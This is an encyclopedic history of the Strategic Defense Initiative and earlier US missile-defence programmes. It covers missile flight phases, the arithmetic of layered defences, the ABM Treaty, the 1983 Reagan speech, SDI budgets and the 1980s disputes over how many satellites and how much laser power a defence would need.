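# The Strategic Defense Initiative and the record of large space-defence programmes, 1983 to 2026

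## How missile defence works and what was tried before 1983

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States government research programme to find ways to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan proposed it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, asking American scientists for the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". For about ten years the Pentagon studied lasers, particle beams and interceptor rockets that would wait in orbit, but none of these became a working defence in space.

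SDI followed earlier US missile-defence programmes and has had successors, most recently Golden Dome, which the second Trump administration began in 2025. According to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by an expert panel of the American Physical Society (APS), the United States has spent more than $400 billion in 2020 dollars on defences against ballistic missiles since 1957, and none has proved effective against a realistic attack by long-range missiles. Most of the reasons stem from how such missiles fly, and Pentagon engineers had described them in writing by 1961.

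### The flight of one missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Its engines burn for only a few minutes. The missile then releases one or more nuclear warheads, which coast through space and fall on their targets. A flight of 11,000 kilometres, about the distance from North Korea to Boston, takes about 40 minutes.

The boost phase is the powered climb after launch, which lasts three to five minutes on current ICBMs. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the bright exhaust within a minute or so of launch, and the target is still a single large rocket with its warheads and any decoys attached. But the glare of the rocket's exhaust also makes it harder for an interceptor to find and hit the much dimmer body.

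The midcourse phase comes next, when the warhead coasts above the atmosphere for 20 to 30 minutes. The defender has the most time in this phase but also the most trouble picking out the warhead, which is only about a metre long and travels with the spent upper stage, scraps of insulation and other debris. With no air to slow anything down, light objects follow the same path as heavy ones. An attacker can therefore add cheap decoys that look like warheads to the defender's sensors, such as balloons of aluminium-coated plastic. The attacker can also hide the real warhead inside a balloon, so that the defender sees only balloons. A defender who shoots at every object soon runs out of interceptors. An attacker could also explode a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere to interfere with radar. The American Physical Society estimates that one megaton at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create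 a region of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and radars would struggle to track anything behind it.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead meets the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and it lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away the light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors for this phase must be close to what they protect, and each battery can cover a city or a military base but not a country.

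The best time to intercept a missile is in the first few minutes, while its engines are burning and it is still a single target. A heavy Soviet missile of the R-36M type could carry as many as ten warheads and 40 decoys, which would give the defender fifty targets a few minutes later. For a liquid-fuelled North Korean missile that burns for 289 seconds, the APS panel allowed 45 seconds for satellites to detect the launch with confidence and another 20 to calculate the missile's path well enough to fire. That leaves an interceptor less than four minutes to reach the missile. An interceptor launched from land, sea or air must typically start within about 500 kilometres of the meeting point and fly at five kilometres a second or more. This is just possible against some missiles from North Korea, which is small and has a long coast. But the Soviet Union kept many of its missiles far inland, where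 no ship or foreign base was close enough.

Basing interceptors in orbit solves the problem of access, but a satellite low enough to be useful cannot stay over one place. It circles the Earth about every hour and a half, so at any given moment most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the world. The number of satellites a defender must keep in orbit for each one within reach is called the absentee ratio, and it became one of the most bitter technical disputes of the 1980s.

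### The arithmetic of layers

Because a defence has weaknesses in every phase of a missile's flight, designers usually propose to attack in several phases. In a layered defence, each layer attacks what the previous one missed. Suppose each of three layers stops a fraction *p* of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, the fraction that passes all three is (1 − *p*)³. The table applies this formula to 10,000 warheads, somewhat fewer than the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed during the Cold War.

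| Each layer stops | Fraction that passes all three | Warheads that arrive, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.027 | 270 |
| 80% | 0.008 | 80 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.000125 | about 1 |

The scheme is attractive because three fairly good layers combine to make a very good defence. But the result depends heavily on the share of warheads each layer is assumed to stop. If that share falls from 90% to 70% in every layer, 27 times as many warheads get through. These figures are also averages. If one warhead gets through on average, the chance that none does is only about 37%. For a nine-in-ten chance that no warhead lands, each layer would have to stop almost 98% of those that reached it.

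Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that whatever made the first layer miss a warhead does not make the second or third more likely to miss it. Real layers share satellites, radars, computers and beliefs about what the enemy's decoys look like. Suppose that in one attack out of twenty a common fault makes all three layers miss every warhead, and that otherwise each layer stops its 90%. The average number of arrivals rises from 10 to about 510, and nearly all of the increase comes from the attacks in which the common fault occurs. The American Physical Society likewise notes that firing several interceptors at one target raises the odds of a hit only if the shots fail for unrelated reasons, and does not help if the interceptors share a design flaw or the defence cannot pick out the warhead.

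Layers can also interfere with each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* notes that some tests in which individual systems hit their targets also exposed failures in linking those systems together. The interference can also be physical. A boost-phase hit that destroys the rocket but not the warhead would leave the midcourse layer to find a tumbling warhead surrounded by debris, which is harder to recognise than an undisturbed one.

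The share of attackers a defence must stop depends on the weapons they carry. In the Second World War, according to the Federation of American Scientists, air defences that shot down 10% of the bombers were effective enough to deter them. Bombers have to return repeatedly, and at that rate of loss only about 35% of the original aircraft survive ten raids. A nuclear missile has to get through only once, and the APS panel estimates that a single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. The panel applied the same reasoning to April 2024, when Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles with conventional warheads at Israel. It estimates that Israeli and American defences stopped 60% to 80% of the missiles that did not fail on their own, and the damage was minimal. The same performance would have been a catastrophe if even one of the missiles that got through had carried a nuclear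 warhead and been aimed at a city.

### Deterrence and the ABM Treaty

According to *Why Golden Dome for America*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Americans relied on the promise of massive nuclear retaliation, not interception, for protection against a large Soviet attack. Under this arrangement, called deterrence, neither side attacks, because each expects the other's surviving weapons to destroy it in return. It works only while both sides believe that enough of their own missiles would survive an attack and reach their targets.

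A defence threatens that belief, which raises two objections that apply even if the technology works. The first is that a defence would feed the arms race. If the United States built a shield, the Soviet Union would build enough extra missiles to get through it, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told Congress in March 1967 of "the virtual certainty that the Soviets will act to maintain their deterrent". President Richard Nixon accepted this argument in 1969 and added that a shield over American cities might look to an opponent like preparation for an attack.

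That worry leads to the second objection, that a defence could encourage a first strike in a crisis. A mediocre defence is of little use against a full-scale attack, but it might cope with the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck first. Its owner therefore has a reason to strike first if war seems unavoidable, and the enemy, knowing this, has a reason to strike even sooner. *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program*, an April 1961 review by the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (ODDR&E), observed that a terminal defence might suit the Soviet Union better than the United States, because it could be very effective against the "disorganized remnant" of an American missile force.

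In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each country promised not to build a defence of its whole territory. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), sets out the terms. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 launchers at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty allowed any laboratory research but limited development and testing in the field to fixed systems on land, which ruled out interceptors in orbit. The two governments also agreed to discuss limits on any future system "based on other physical principles", a phrase that became very important once lasers were considered for missile defence. Either party could leave on six months' notice, as the United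 States did in 2002.

Before Reagan's speech, supporters and critics of the treaty already disagreed about whether it had achieved its purpose. Supporters had expected both sides to build fewer missiles once there were no defences to overcome, but neither side did. The United States more than doubled its deliverable strategic warheads in the early and middle 1970s, largely by putting several warheads on each missile. Officials had justified this programme as a way through Soviet defences, then continued it after the treaty had limited those defences to almost nothing. Critics concluded that the theory of action and reaction was wrong, and that the Soviet Union was using the time to gain the ability to destroy American missiles in their silos. Supporters replied that the race might have been even faster with defences on both sides, and OTA's analysts conceded that nobody could test this because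 the treaty had been in force. The record is evidence against the simple version of the theory, because arsenals grew for several reasons and the other side's defences were only one of them. But it does not show that a large defence would have provoked no response.

### Interceptors in orbit: Project BAMBI

The idea of destroying missiles from orbit was 25 years old by the time of Reagan's 1983 speech. In early 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and assigned it Project Defender, a programme to explore defences beyond those already under development. *Missile Defense* (Kaplan 2008), a short official history from the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, quotes an ARPA official as saying that researchers were "to forget about present engineering limitations". The project produced BAMBI (Ballistic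 Missile Boost Intercept), a family of designs for satellites that would fire small interceptors at missiles during their boost phase.

BAMBI's interceptors would carry no nuclear charge and would destroy a missile by colliding with it, a method now called hit-to-kill. A 1960 Defender paper, quoted in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, reported computer simulations in which interceptors of about 50 pounds, homing on the missile's heat, came within one or two feet of the target. The paper added that one pound of material striking a warhead at ICBM speed releases as much energy as six pounds of TNT. This is right, because a kilogram moving at seven kilometres a second carries about 24.5 million joules of kinetic energy, and a kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million.

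The Pentagon's 1961 review objected to the scheme's size and cost without disputing that physics. The scheme would need tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, at an annual cost that "would run into billions and quite possibly tens of billions". All the designs relied on infrared homing, a harder task than the one facing the warning satellites of the day, which had yet to show that they could tell a rocket from a sunlit cloud. The Soviet Union might also build missiles that burned out faster, or launch many at once from one area, where only a few interceptors would be overhead. The reviewers called the whole concept "extremely dubious". At the time it consisted of a limited study and some work on infrared techniques. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1963, but the same objections were all raised again in the 1980s.

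### From Nike Zeus to Safeguard

Meanwhile, in February 1957, the Army began to develop Nike Zeus, a ground-based, nuclear-armed interceptor that radars would steer towards incoming warheads in the last part of their flight. The Army wanted it to protect the whole country against Soviet ICBMs. By mid-1961 the programme had cost more than $900 million, and the Pentagon expected development alone to reach about $1.7 billion. Deployment would have cost another $1.2 billion for four batteries, or $8 billion for seventy.

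Zeus could hit a warhead, as tests in 1962 showed, and the ODDR&E reviewers had not doubted that it would. They objected that it could not handle enough targets, and wrote that the prospect of really protecting the population from a mass attack "is bleak, has always been so". A standard pair of batteries could engage six targets at a time, about every 30 seconds, until the missiles ran out. If decoys accompanied the warheads, the crews would have to hold their fire until the atmosphere had separated the two, and the area each battery could protect would shrink quickly. One nuclear explosion nearby would destroy the radars. Even if Zeus worked, cities without fallout shelters would not be safe, because the attacker could set off bombs on the ground beyond its range and the wind would carry the fallout to them. The attacker could also add decoys and warheads more cheaply than the defender could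 add interceptors, an underlying problem that SDI's planners would later turn into a formal test.

They did not recommend giving up. A partial defence would complicate an enemy's plans and might stop a small or accidental attack, and research on defence taught the United States how to get its own missiles past Soviet defences. The programme continued for another fifteen years because of similar optimism about lesser purposes, despite pessimism about the main one, and its purpose changed three times in that period.

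In January 1963 the Pentagon replaced Zeus with Nike-X. The new system's radars steered their beams electronically and could track many objects at once. Its interceptor, Sprint, had a range of about 25 miles and was fast enough to be launched after the atmosphere had stripped away the decoys. In 1965 the Army added Spartan, which had a range of several hundred miles and would use the X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space to disable several warheads at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted Spartans to cover the whole country and Sprints to protect 25 cities at first and 52 later. McNamara thought the system might have some effect against existing Soviet missiles but very little against later ones.

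Congress voted money for it anyway, partly because the Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow. In a speech on 18 September 1967, McNamara explained why a defence against the Soviet Union was pointless, then announced that the United States would deploy a small system, called Sentinel, against China, which had exploded its first hydrogen bomb that June. People who lived near the proposed sites complained because they did not want nuclear missiles near their homes. Sentinel's advocates had instead expected complaints from cities that the plan left out.

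Nixon halted Sentinel in 1969 and brought back much the same equipment under the name Safeguard, with up to twelve sites and the new task of protecting American missile silos. This was easier than defending a city. A buried silo can survive a fairly close explosion, so the interceptor can be fired later, and some losses are acceptable as long as enough missiles survive to retaliate. Even so, a Senate proposal to delay the programme failed only on a tied vote, 50 to 50. The ABM Treaty and its protocol then cut Safeguard to a single site near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

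The Safeguard site became operational in April 1975, though Kaplan dates its operation from October, and it closed in February 1976 on Congress's orders. A Soviet attack could easily have overwhelmed its interceptors, and the explosions of their own nuclear warheads would have blinded the radars that guided them. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the decision more mildly, as a judgement that such limited protection did not justify its cost. Kaplan adds that Safeguard had by then served its purpose as a bargaining chip in the talks with Moscow. The Air Force kept using the large radar to watch for missiles.

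## What the Strategic Defense Initiative proposed, 1983 to 1985

When Reagan went on television on 23 March 1983, the United States had been without a defence against long-range missiles for seven years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), about 80% of his 4,500-word speech dealt with the need to rearm against the Soviet Union, and he left missile defence for the end. He asked what would happen if free people no longer had to depend on the threat of retaliation, because their governments could "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles" before they landed.

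Reagan cautioned that the work would take "years, probably decades", and that the United States would have to keep its nuclear deterrent in the meantime. He also acknowledged that an opponent might see defences paired with offensive missiles as "fostering an aggressive policy". That night he ordered only an effort to define a research programme, within the limits of the ABM Treaty.

Reagan did not name a weapon, a cost or a deployment date, or say how many warheads might still get through. It was also unclear what the defence was supposed to stop. He spoke of making "nuclear weapons" obsolete, but the research was to deal with "strategic nuclear missiles", although bombers and cruise missiles also carry nuclear weapons. A year later his Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, said the programme aimed at a "thoroughly reliable" defence against cruise missiles as well. The Congressional Budget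 Office's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative 1985-1989* (1984) pointed out that SDI's budget covered research on ballistic missiles only. The press was already calling the idea "Star Wars".

### Where the idea came from

Reagan was interested in missile defence before he became president. *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) describes his visit as a candidate in July 1979 to the command centre in Colorado that tracks missiles and satellites. He asked the commanding general what could be done about a Soviet missile heading for an American city, and the general replied that his staff could only warn the city's officials. Within days an aide, Martin Anderson, drafted a memorandum suggesting that Reagan propose a "protective missile system". Another adviser, Michael Deaver, liked the idea but kept it out of the campaign because he feared that opponents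 would use it to portray Reagan as a hawk.

Several advocates then lobbied the new administration, but they disagreed about which weapon to build. Daniel Graham, a retired Army general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, founded a group called High Frontier in 1981. He wanted to put interceptors on satellites, much as in BAMBI, and thought this could be done with existing components for about $24 billion. Specialists at the Pentagon's research agency, by then renamed DARPA, studied the plan with High Frontier's representatives. They concluded that the system would not work against the missiles the Soviet Union already had and would cost $200 billion to $300 billion to buy.

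Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming preferred orbiting chemical lasers, which are powered by a chemical reaction. In 1982 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for extra money for laser defences. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, promoted the X-ray laser, a device powered by a nuclear explosion. He met Reagan at the White House twice in 1982. Teller did not support the satellite schemes, and told a congressional committee that battle stations in space "are much too vulnerable".

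Accounts differ on whose advice mattered most. In the official text of the speech, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan credited his advisers, "including in particular the Joint Chiefs of Staff". Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* supports him, reporting that Robert McFarlane, then a fairly junior White House official, worked out the case with Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, who put it to Reagan when the Chiefs had lunch with him on 11 February 1983. Lakoff and York instead emphasise Reagan's own convictions and a small circle of political supporters, and say he decided without consulting his cabinet. Reagan later said he had thought of it on his own.

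These versions can be reconciled. Anderson's memorandum shows that Reagan was receptive well before Teller or the Chiefs reached him as president. The lunch probably persuaded him that he had military backing, but it was not a technical review. The DARPA specialists who had carried out such a review a year earlier saw no grounds for expecting a defence that the Soviet Union could not counter, or that would cost less than the missiles needed to defeat it. The speech was also drafted in a hurry. Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 23 March 1983 that work on it had gone on for about 72 hours, "right down to deadline".

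### The two panels

Reagan commissioned the expert studies after announcing the goal. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led more than 50 scientists and engineers who studied the technology. Fred Hoffman led a smaller group of outside experts who studied strategy.

Fletcher's team wrote in the public summary, the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), that "powerful new technologies" justified a major research effort, but they did not conclude that a defence would work. They thought that nobody could make an informed decision about building a system before the end of the 1980s, that the hardest problems needed ten to twenty years of research, and that an effective defence would not come before the twenty-first century. Physics Today reported in December 1983 that the team admitted to taking "an optimistic view of newly emerging technologies".

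The largest attack they considered was a simultaneous launch of more than 3,000 missiles carrying over 30,000 warheads. They proposed a layered defence against this, outlined below by phase of flight.

| Phase | Sensors | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Satellites watching every launch area for rocket exhaust | Space-based interceptors, or lasers and particle beams |
| Release of warheads | Satellites watching each object as it leaves the missile | The same weapons as in the boost phase |
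| Midcourse | Infrared satellites to find cold objects against the background of space, and lasers to track them | Cheap hit-to-kill interceptors |
| Terminal | Infrared sensors on high-flying aircraft, with a laser or radar for the final position | Fast non-nuclear interceptors, colliding with warheads high in the atmosphere |

The team relied most on the boost phase, where they thought one hit might spare the later layers a hundred objects or more. The next best chance came while the missile's last stage was releasing its load, because sensors might then see which objects were warheads. The system was then to follow every suspicious object from "birth to death", with each set of sensors passing its tracks to the next.

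A battle-management system would coordinate the defence. Each layer would have its own computers and rules for firing, and would work partly on its own. The team estimated that the software would need about 10 million lines of code and judged it harder to develop than the hardware, which had to run for ten years without maintenance. The team also wanted a new heavy rocket to launch platforms of up to 100 tonnes.

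Hoffman (1983), in *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*, recommended building "intermediate" systems because a nearly leakproof defence might take a very long time or prove unattainable. One, which the ABM Treaty allowed, would protect allied forces in Europe and elsewhere from shorter-range missiles. Another would guard a few critical sites in the United States, such as command centres, and might later grow into a two-layer defence with ground-based interceptors guided by sensors in space. A limited boost-phase system might also be worth having, even if the Soviet Union could eventually defeat it, because it would force the Soviets to spend money replacing their largest rockets.

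### The office and its budget

On 6 January 1984 Reagan signed *Strategic Defense Initiative*, the directive that started the programme. He told the Pentagon to follow the Fletcher team's plan and to concentrate on non-nuclear weapons, with some nuclear research as insurance against a sudden Soviet deployment. The programme's manager was to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson of the Air Force, who had been running the Space Shuttle programme, got the job, and his office became the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO). It controlled the money and the plan, while the armed services and other defence agencies kept managing the research.

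The Congressional Budget Office estimated that SDI would cost nearly $26 billion over six years. The yearly figures rose from $991 million in 1984 to $1.8 billion in 1985 and $3.8 billion in 1986, and press reports said they would reach $7.4 billion in 1989. The total for 1985 to 1989 was $24.2 billion. By 1989 SDI would account for 16% of the Pentagon's research budget, up from 4%.

Much of this was not new money. Abrahamson told Congress that before SDI existed, the Pentagon had already planned to spend about $15 billion on similar research over those five years, so the increase was about $9 billion. In 1984 all but $50 million came from existing programmes. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense*, a review by supporters at a conservative think tank, lists planned spending of $10.5 billion on sensors and $11.7 billion on weapons. That left between $2 billion and $4 billion for everything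 else, including the battle-management software that Fletcher's team had expected to be very difficult.

### Two aims

Reagan had spoken of protecting people, but in his directive ten months later he stated the purpose as "enhancing deterrence", which is a much easier task. Even a defence that could never save the cities can strengthen deterrence by making Soviet planners doubt that a first strike would destroy enough American missiles to be worth attempting.

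Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, wrote in a newspaper column in September 1984 that a defence of the population would have to be nearly 100% effective, but that protecting even half of the land-based missiles and air bases "would add hugely to deterrence".

A simple calculation supports him. It assumes that the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each of 1,000 missile silos, and that each warhead that arrives has an 80% chance of destroying its silo. With no defence, a silo survives only if both warheads fail, a chance of 0.2 × 0.2, so about 40 silos are left. If a defence stops half of the warheads at random, each warhead's chance of destroying its silo falls to 40%, the silo's chance of surviving both rises to 0.6 × 0.6, and about 360 are left. To leave fewer than 40, the attacker would need seven warheads for each silo instead of two.

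If the same defence faced 10,000 warheads aimed at cities, 5,000 would get through. Fletcher's team gave the example of a defence with three layers, each stopping 90% of the warheads that reached it. Even that defence would let through about 30 warheads in the largest attack they considered.

Officials moved between the two aims for the next two years. Weinberger promised a "thoroughly reliable" defence after the directive was issued. The Pentagon's 1985 report to Congress listed both a better basis for deterrence and the elimination of the missile threat as goals of the programme. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the official statements that year and concluded that protecting the population against a determined Soviet effort "does not appear to be a goal" of SDI. Some supporters complained in the Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic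 Defense* that the directive had "diluted" what Reagan set out to do.

The ambiguity made SDI hard to argue against. Showing that some warheads would always get through refuted the first aim but not the second, more modest one. Theモdest aim was still open to the old objection that a partial defence might tempt its owner to strike first. Kissinger listed this among the questions to settle before any deployment, though he thought the danger should not arise if both sides had limited defences.

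### The supporters' case

Reagan made the moral argument himself when he asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" Hoffman's group agreed and called threats of massive destruction "increasingly hollow and morally unacceptable". They argued that allies were losing faith in an American promise to start a nuclear war on their behalf, now that the Soviet Union could reply in kind.

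Supporters also thought the technology had changed since the 1960s. Fletcher's team wrote that there were now several reliable ways to attack a missile in its boost phase, where once there had been none. Laser imaging and new radars might distinguish warheads from decoys, and an attacker who could fool any one sensor would find it much harder to fool several different kinds. These were reasonable grounds for research, but they were forecasts about equipment that nobody had yet assembled into a working defence. The team went further than the evidence when it wrote that such advances "appear to eliminate the difficulties of midcourse intercept".

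Gerold Yonas, who had led the Fletcher team's panel on directed-energy weapons, stressed that SDI was a research programme. Yonas (1985), in *Strategic Defense Initiative*, described its purpose as finding out whether a defence "could be feasible". In his view, the United States was not committing itself to build anything, and it needed the knowledge anyway in case the Soviet Union deployed a defence first. Soviet scientists were working on lasers and particle beams, but Lakoff and York reply that Air Force and intelligence reviewers had examined the most alarming reports of a Soviet beam weapon in the late 1970s and rejected them as greatly exaggerated.

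Supporters answered the arms-race objection with an economic argument, which depended entirely on a defence costing less than the missiles needed to overcome it. In that case, they argued, the Soviet Union would fall behind by building more missiles and would do better to negotiate. Both sides could then cut their missiles while they added defences.

### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, the administration's senior adviser on arms control, made that assumption a condition of deployment. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, he proposed deep cuts in offensive weapons over ten years, then a gradual shift towards non-nuclear defences, and eventually the elimination of all nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. He also said that before the United States deployed a defence, it had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and "cost-effective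 at the margins", as reported in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

Survival mattered because the Soviet Union could otherwise begin a war by shooting down the satellites. Fletcher's team had already warned of ground-based lasers, mines in orbit and clouds of metal fragments. Under the marginal cost test, adding defence must cost less than the extra offence needed to overcome it. If it costs more, the attacker can keep adding missiles until the defender runs out of money.

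Graham claimed that Nitze had written the criteria to kill SDI. General William Burns, who had worked for Nitze in earlier arms talks, replied that they were meant to kill only an "early, imprudent deployment". The earlier studies support Burns's account. In 1983 Hoffman's group had already asked for defences that were hard to attack and could "compete favorably in cost" with Soviet missiles, and Fletcher's team had written that an interceptor should cost less than a warhead.

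An example with invented prices shows how the test works. Suppose that one more Soviet warhead costs $10 million, including its share of the missile's cost, and that the defender fires two interceptors at each target, at $2 million each. Stopping the extra warhead costs $4 million, so the defence passes. If the warhead travels with two decoys that cost $100,000 each and that the defender cannot tell from the warhead, the attacker spends $10.2 million, but the defender must spend $12 million to shoot at all three objects, and the defence fails. With nine decoys, the attacker spends $10.9 million and the defender $40 million.

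The interceptors are equally accurate in every case, so the result depends on whether the sensors can pick out the warhead. Hitting missiles in their boost phase avoids the decoys, but the absentee ratio multiplies the cost of interceptors based in orbit.

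## The dispute over lasers, particle beams and satellite numbers, 1984 to 1987

To apply Nitze's marginal cost test to weapons in orbit, both sides had to know how many satellites the United States would need. Physicists could estimate the number before anyone had built a weapon, and it was the subject of one of their first public disputes over SDI.

### How many satellites

The calculation starts with interceptors spread evenly around the Earth at a height *h*. Together they patrol a sphere with an area of 4π(*R* + *h*)², where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. Each interceptor covers a circle of about π*r*², where *r* is the distance it can fly before the missile's engines burn out. Dividing the sphere by the circle gives the absentee ratio:

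absentee ratio = 4(*R* + *h*)² ÷ *r*²

An interceptor that flies at six kilometres a second for 120 seconds travels 720 kilometres, so it can cover a circle of 1.63 million square kilometres. A sphere around the Earth at an orbital height of 500 kilometres has an area of 593 million square kilometres, so on average only one interceptor in 364 is within range of a given launch site. The interceptor also has to descend, which shortens its horizontal reach. If the missile is 300 kilometres below the orbit, only about one in 440 is within range.

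The ratio is very sensitive to flight time, because halving the flight time halves the reach and cuts the area to a quarter. The table does not include the descent.

| Flight time | Reach | Interceptors in orbit for each one in range, spread evenly | The same, in orbits inclined at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 1,440 km | 91 | 58 |
| 180 seconds | 1,080 km | 162 | 103 |
| 120 seconds | 720 km | 364 | 231 |
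| 60 seconds | 360 km | 1,457 | 925 |

The last column accounts for a better choice of orbit. A satellite's inclination, the angle between its orbit and the equator, sets how far north and south it travels. Satellites spend more of their time near those limits. Those in orbits inclined at 60° are about 1.6 times as dense over latitude 50° north, roughly where the Soviet Union kept its heaviest missiles, as they would be if spread evenly around the Earth. In Physics and Society (1987), a newsletter for members of the APS, Paul Craig gave about 60° as the best inclination for attacking Soviet ICBMs.

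The time interceptors have to reach a missile depends on how long its boost phase lasts. Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, put the boost phase of the SS-18, NATO's name for the R-36M, at five minutes, and that of the MX, a new American missile, at three. If the defender needs 65 seconds to detect a launch and calculate the missile's path, as the APS panel of 2025 assumed for a North Korean missile, interceptors have almost four minutes to reach an SS-18 but less than two to reach a missile like the MX.

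An attacker can shorten this time further with a fast-burn booster, a rocket that burns its fuel much faster. Carter cited studies for the Pentagon that found a rocket about the size of the MX could burn out in less than a minute, at an altitude of 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried 25% less payload. The interceptor in the example would not yet have received the order to fire. Even with a full 60 seconds of flight, it would cover only 360 kilometres, and the rocket would burn out more than 400 kilometres below the interceptor's orbit. The defender could use lower orbits, but air drag would bring the satellites down sooner.

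The number of missiles launched at once matters as much as the time. Carter described the SS-18s as six wings of about 50 missiles each. If one wing launches all 50 together and each interceptor can hit one missile, the defender needs 50 interceptors within range. With two minutes of flight time and the better orbits, that means about 11,500 in orbit. The same fleet could deal with all six wings if they were far enough apart, because each wing would face a different part of it. But if the Soviet Union put all 300 missiles in one place, the defender would need more than 69,000 interceptors. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs*, technical studies have repeatedly found that stopping even a few missiles in their boost phase takes hundreds or thousands of satellites.

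### How far a laser reaches

A laser beam crosses 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second, so flight time no longer limits the weapon's reach. The limit comes instead from the spreading of the beam. Amnon Yariv, in *Star Wars Technology*, a 1988 article by a laser physicist who had served on the APS panel described below, gives the power needed to damage a missile as

*P* = *I* × π(*dλ*/*D*)²

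Here *I* is the intensity that burns through the missile's skin, *d* is the distance, *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *D* is the diameter of the mirror that aims the beam. The term in brackets is the radius of the spot on the target. The required power quadruples if the distance doubles, and falls to a quarter if the mirror is twice as wide. It doubles if the attacker makes the missile twice as hard.

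Yariv put the intensity needed at the target at about 30,000 watts per square centimetre for one second. With a wavelength of one micrometre, a ten-metre mirror and a target 1,800 kilometres away, the spot is about 36 centimetres across and the laser needs about 30 megawatts. A ground-based laser sending its beam through the air to mirrors in space needs as much as a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, because of losses on the way.

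A ten-metre mirror was as large as the biggest telescope then under construction, and the defence would need dozens. Two or three mirrors in orbit would have the whole Soviet Union in view, but they would not have time to attack every missile. Yariv calculated that 12 mirrors had to be in position to attack 1,500 missiles that burn for one minute, at half a second per missile. He put the absentee ratio, the number of mirrors in orbit for each one in position, at about five. This was much lower than for interceptors because each mirror covers a large area. The defence would therefore need 60 mirrors in low orbits, plus a dozen more in high orbits to relay the beams.

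### The quarrel of 1984 and 1985

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of SDI, published a much higher number in March 1984. Its report *Space-Based Missile Defense* had nine authors, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, and The New York Review of Books printed extracts. In October, Bethe, Garwin and two colleagues made the technical case again in Scientific American.

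The report overestimated the number of laser satellites needed by a factor of 30. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the director of SDIO, described the error in a letter to Physics Today in July 1986. The group had estimated that the United States would need 2,400 laser satellites of a standard design to defeat the 1,400 ICBMs the Soviet Union already had. In January 1985 Garwin wrote to Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with a new figure of 79.

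According to Worden, Garwin also accepted that the number of satellites needed grows only as the square root of the number of missiles. If the defender doubles the fleet, each satellite has half as many missiles to attack, and the missiles are closer on average, so each one takes about half as long to burn through. The doubled fleet can therefore destroy four times as many missiles. If the Soviet Union doubled its force to 2,800 missiles, the defender would need about 112 satellites instead of 79.

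Carter reported that a small American missile with a fast-burn booster would cost $10 million to $15 million. At that price 1,400 more missiles would cost $14 billion to $21 billion, and the defence would pass the marginal cost test if each of the 33 extra satellites cost less than about $420 million to $640 million. But the square-root rule holds only when the missiles are spread over a wide area. The Soviet Union would choose where to put its new silos, and if it put them close together, most of the satellites would be too far away to attack the missiles. The number of satellites needed would then rise roughly in proportion to the number of missiles.

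The correction embarrassed the critics, who had used the high figure to argue that the idea was absurd. It removed one reason for calling a laser defence impossible, but all these estimates assumed a working laser. Canavan and Hammond, in *Constellation Sizing for Modest Directed Energy Platforms*, acknowledged that discussion had concentrated on large lasers and mirrors "which require development", and looked for smaller ones that the United States could deploy sooner.

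The paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who became Secretary of Defense in 2015, caused a more bitter argument. He wrote it under contract for OTA with full access to secret material, and the office published it in April 1984. He found that the secret details mattered little, because the important features of the weapons followed from well-known physics and the plans were still too vague. He wrote that all the schemes for turning the technology into a defence were "only paper concepts".

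On 4 June the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper because of "serious errors". It sent two critiques, one by scientists at Los Alamos and one by a contractor. Three prominent scientists who supported SDI, Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz, wrote to the Senate to back the Pentagon. OTA refused a request for a review panel chosen by both sides, and instead sent the matter to experts whom it would not name at first. Worden complained that these reviewers had already opposed SDI on political grounds, and that their one-page summary did not answer the technical points. Garwin replied that a general who had served on Fletcher's team found the Pentagon's critique incompetent, but Worden said the general had read only a press release.

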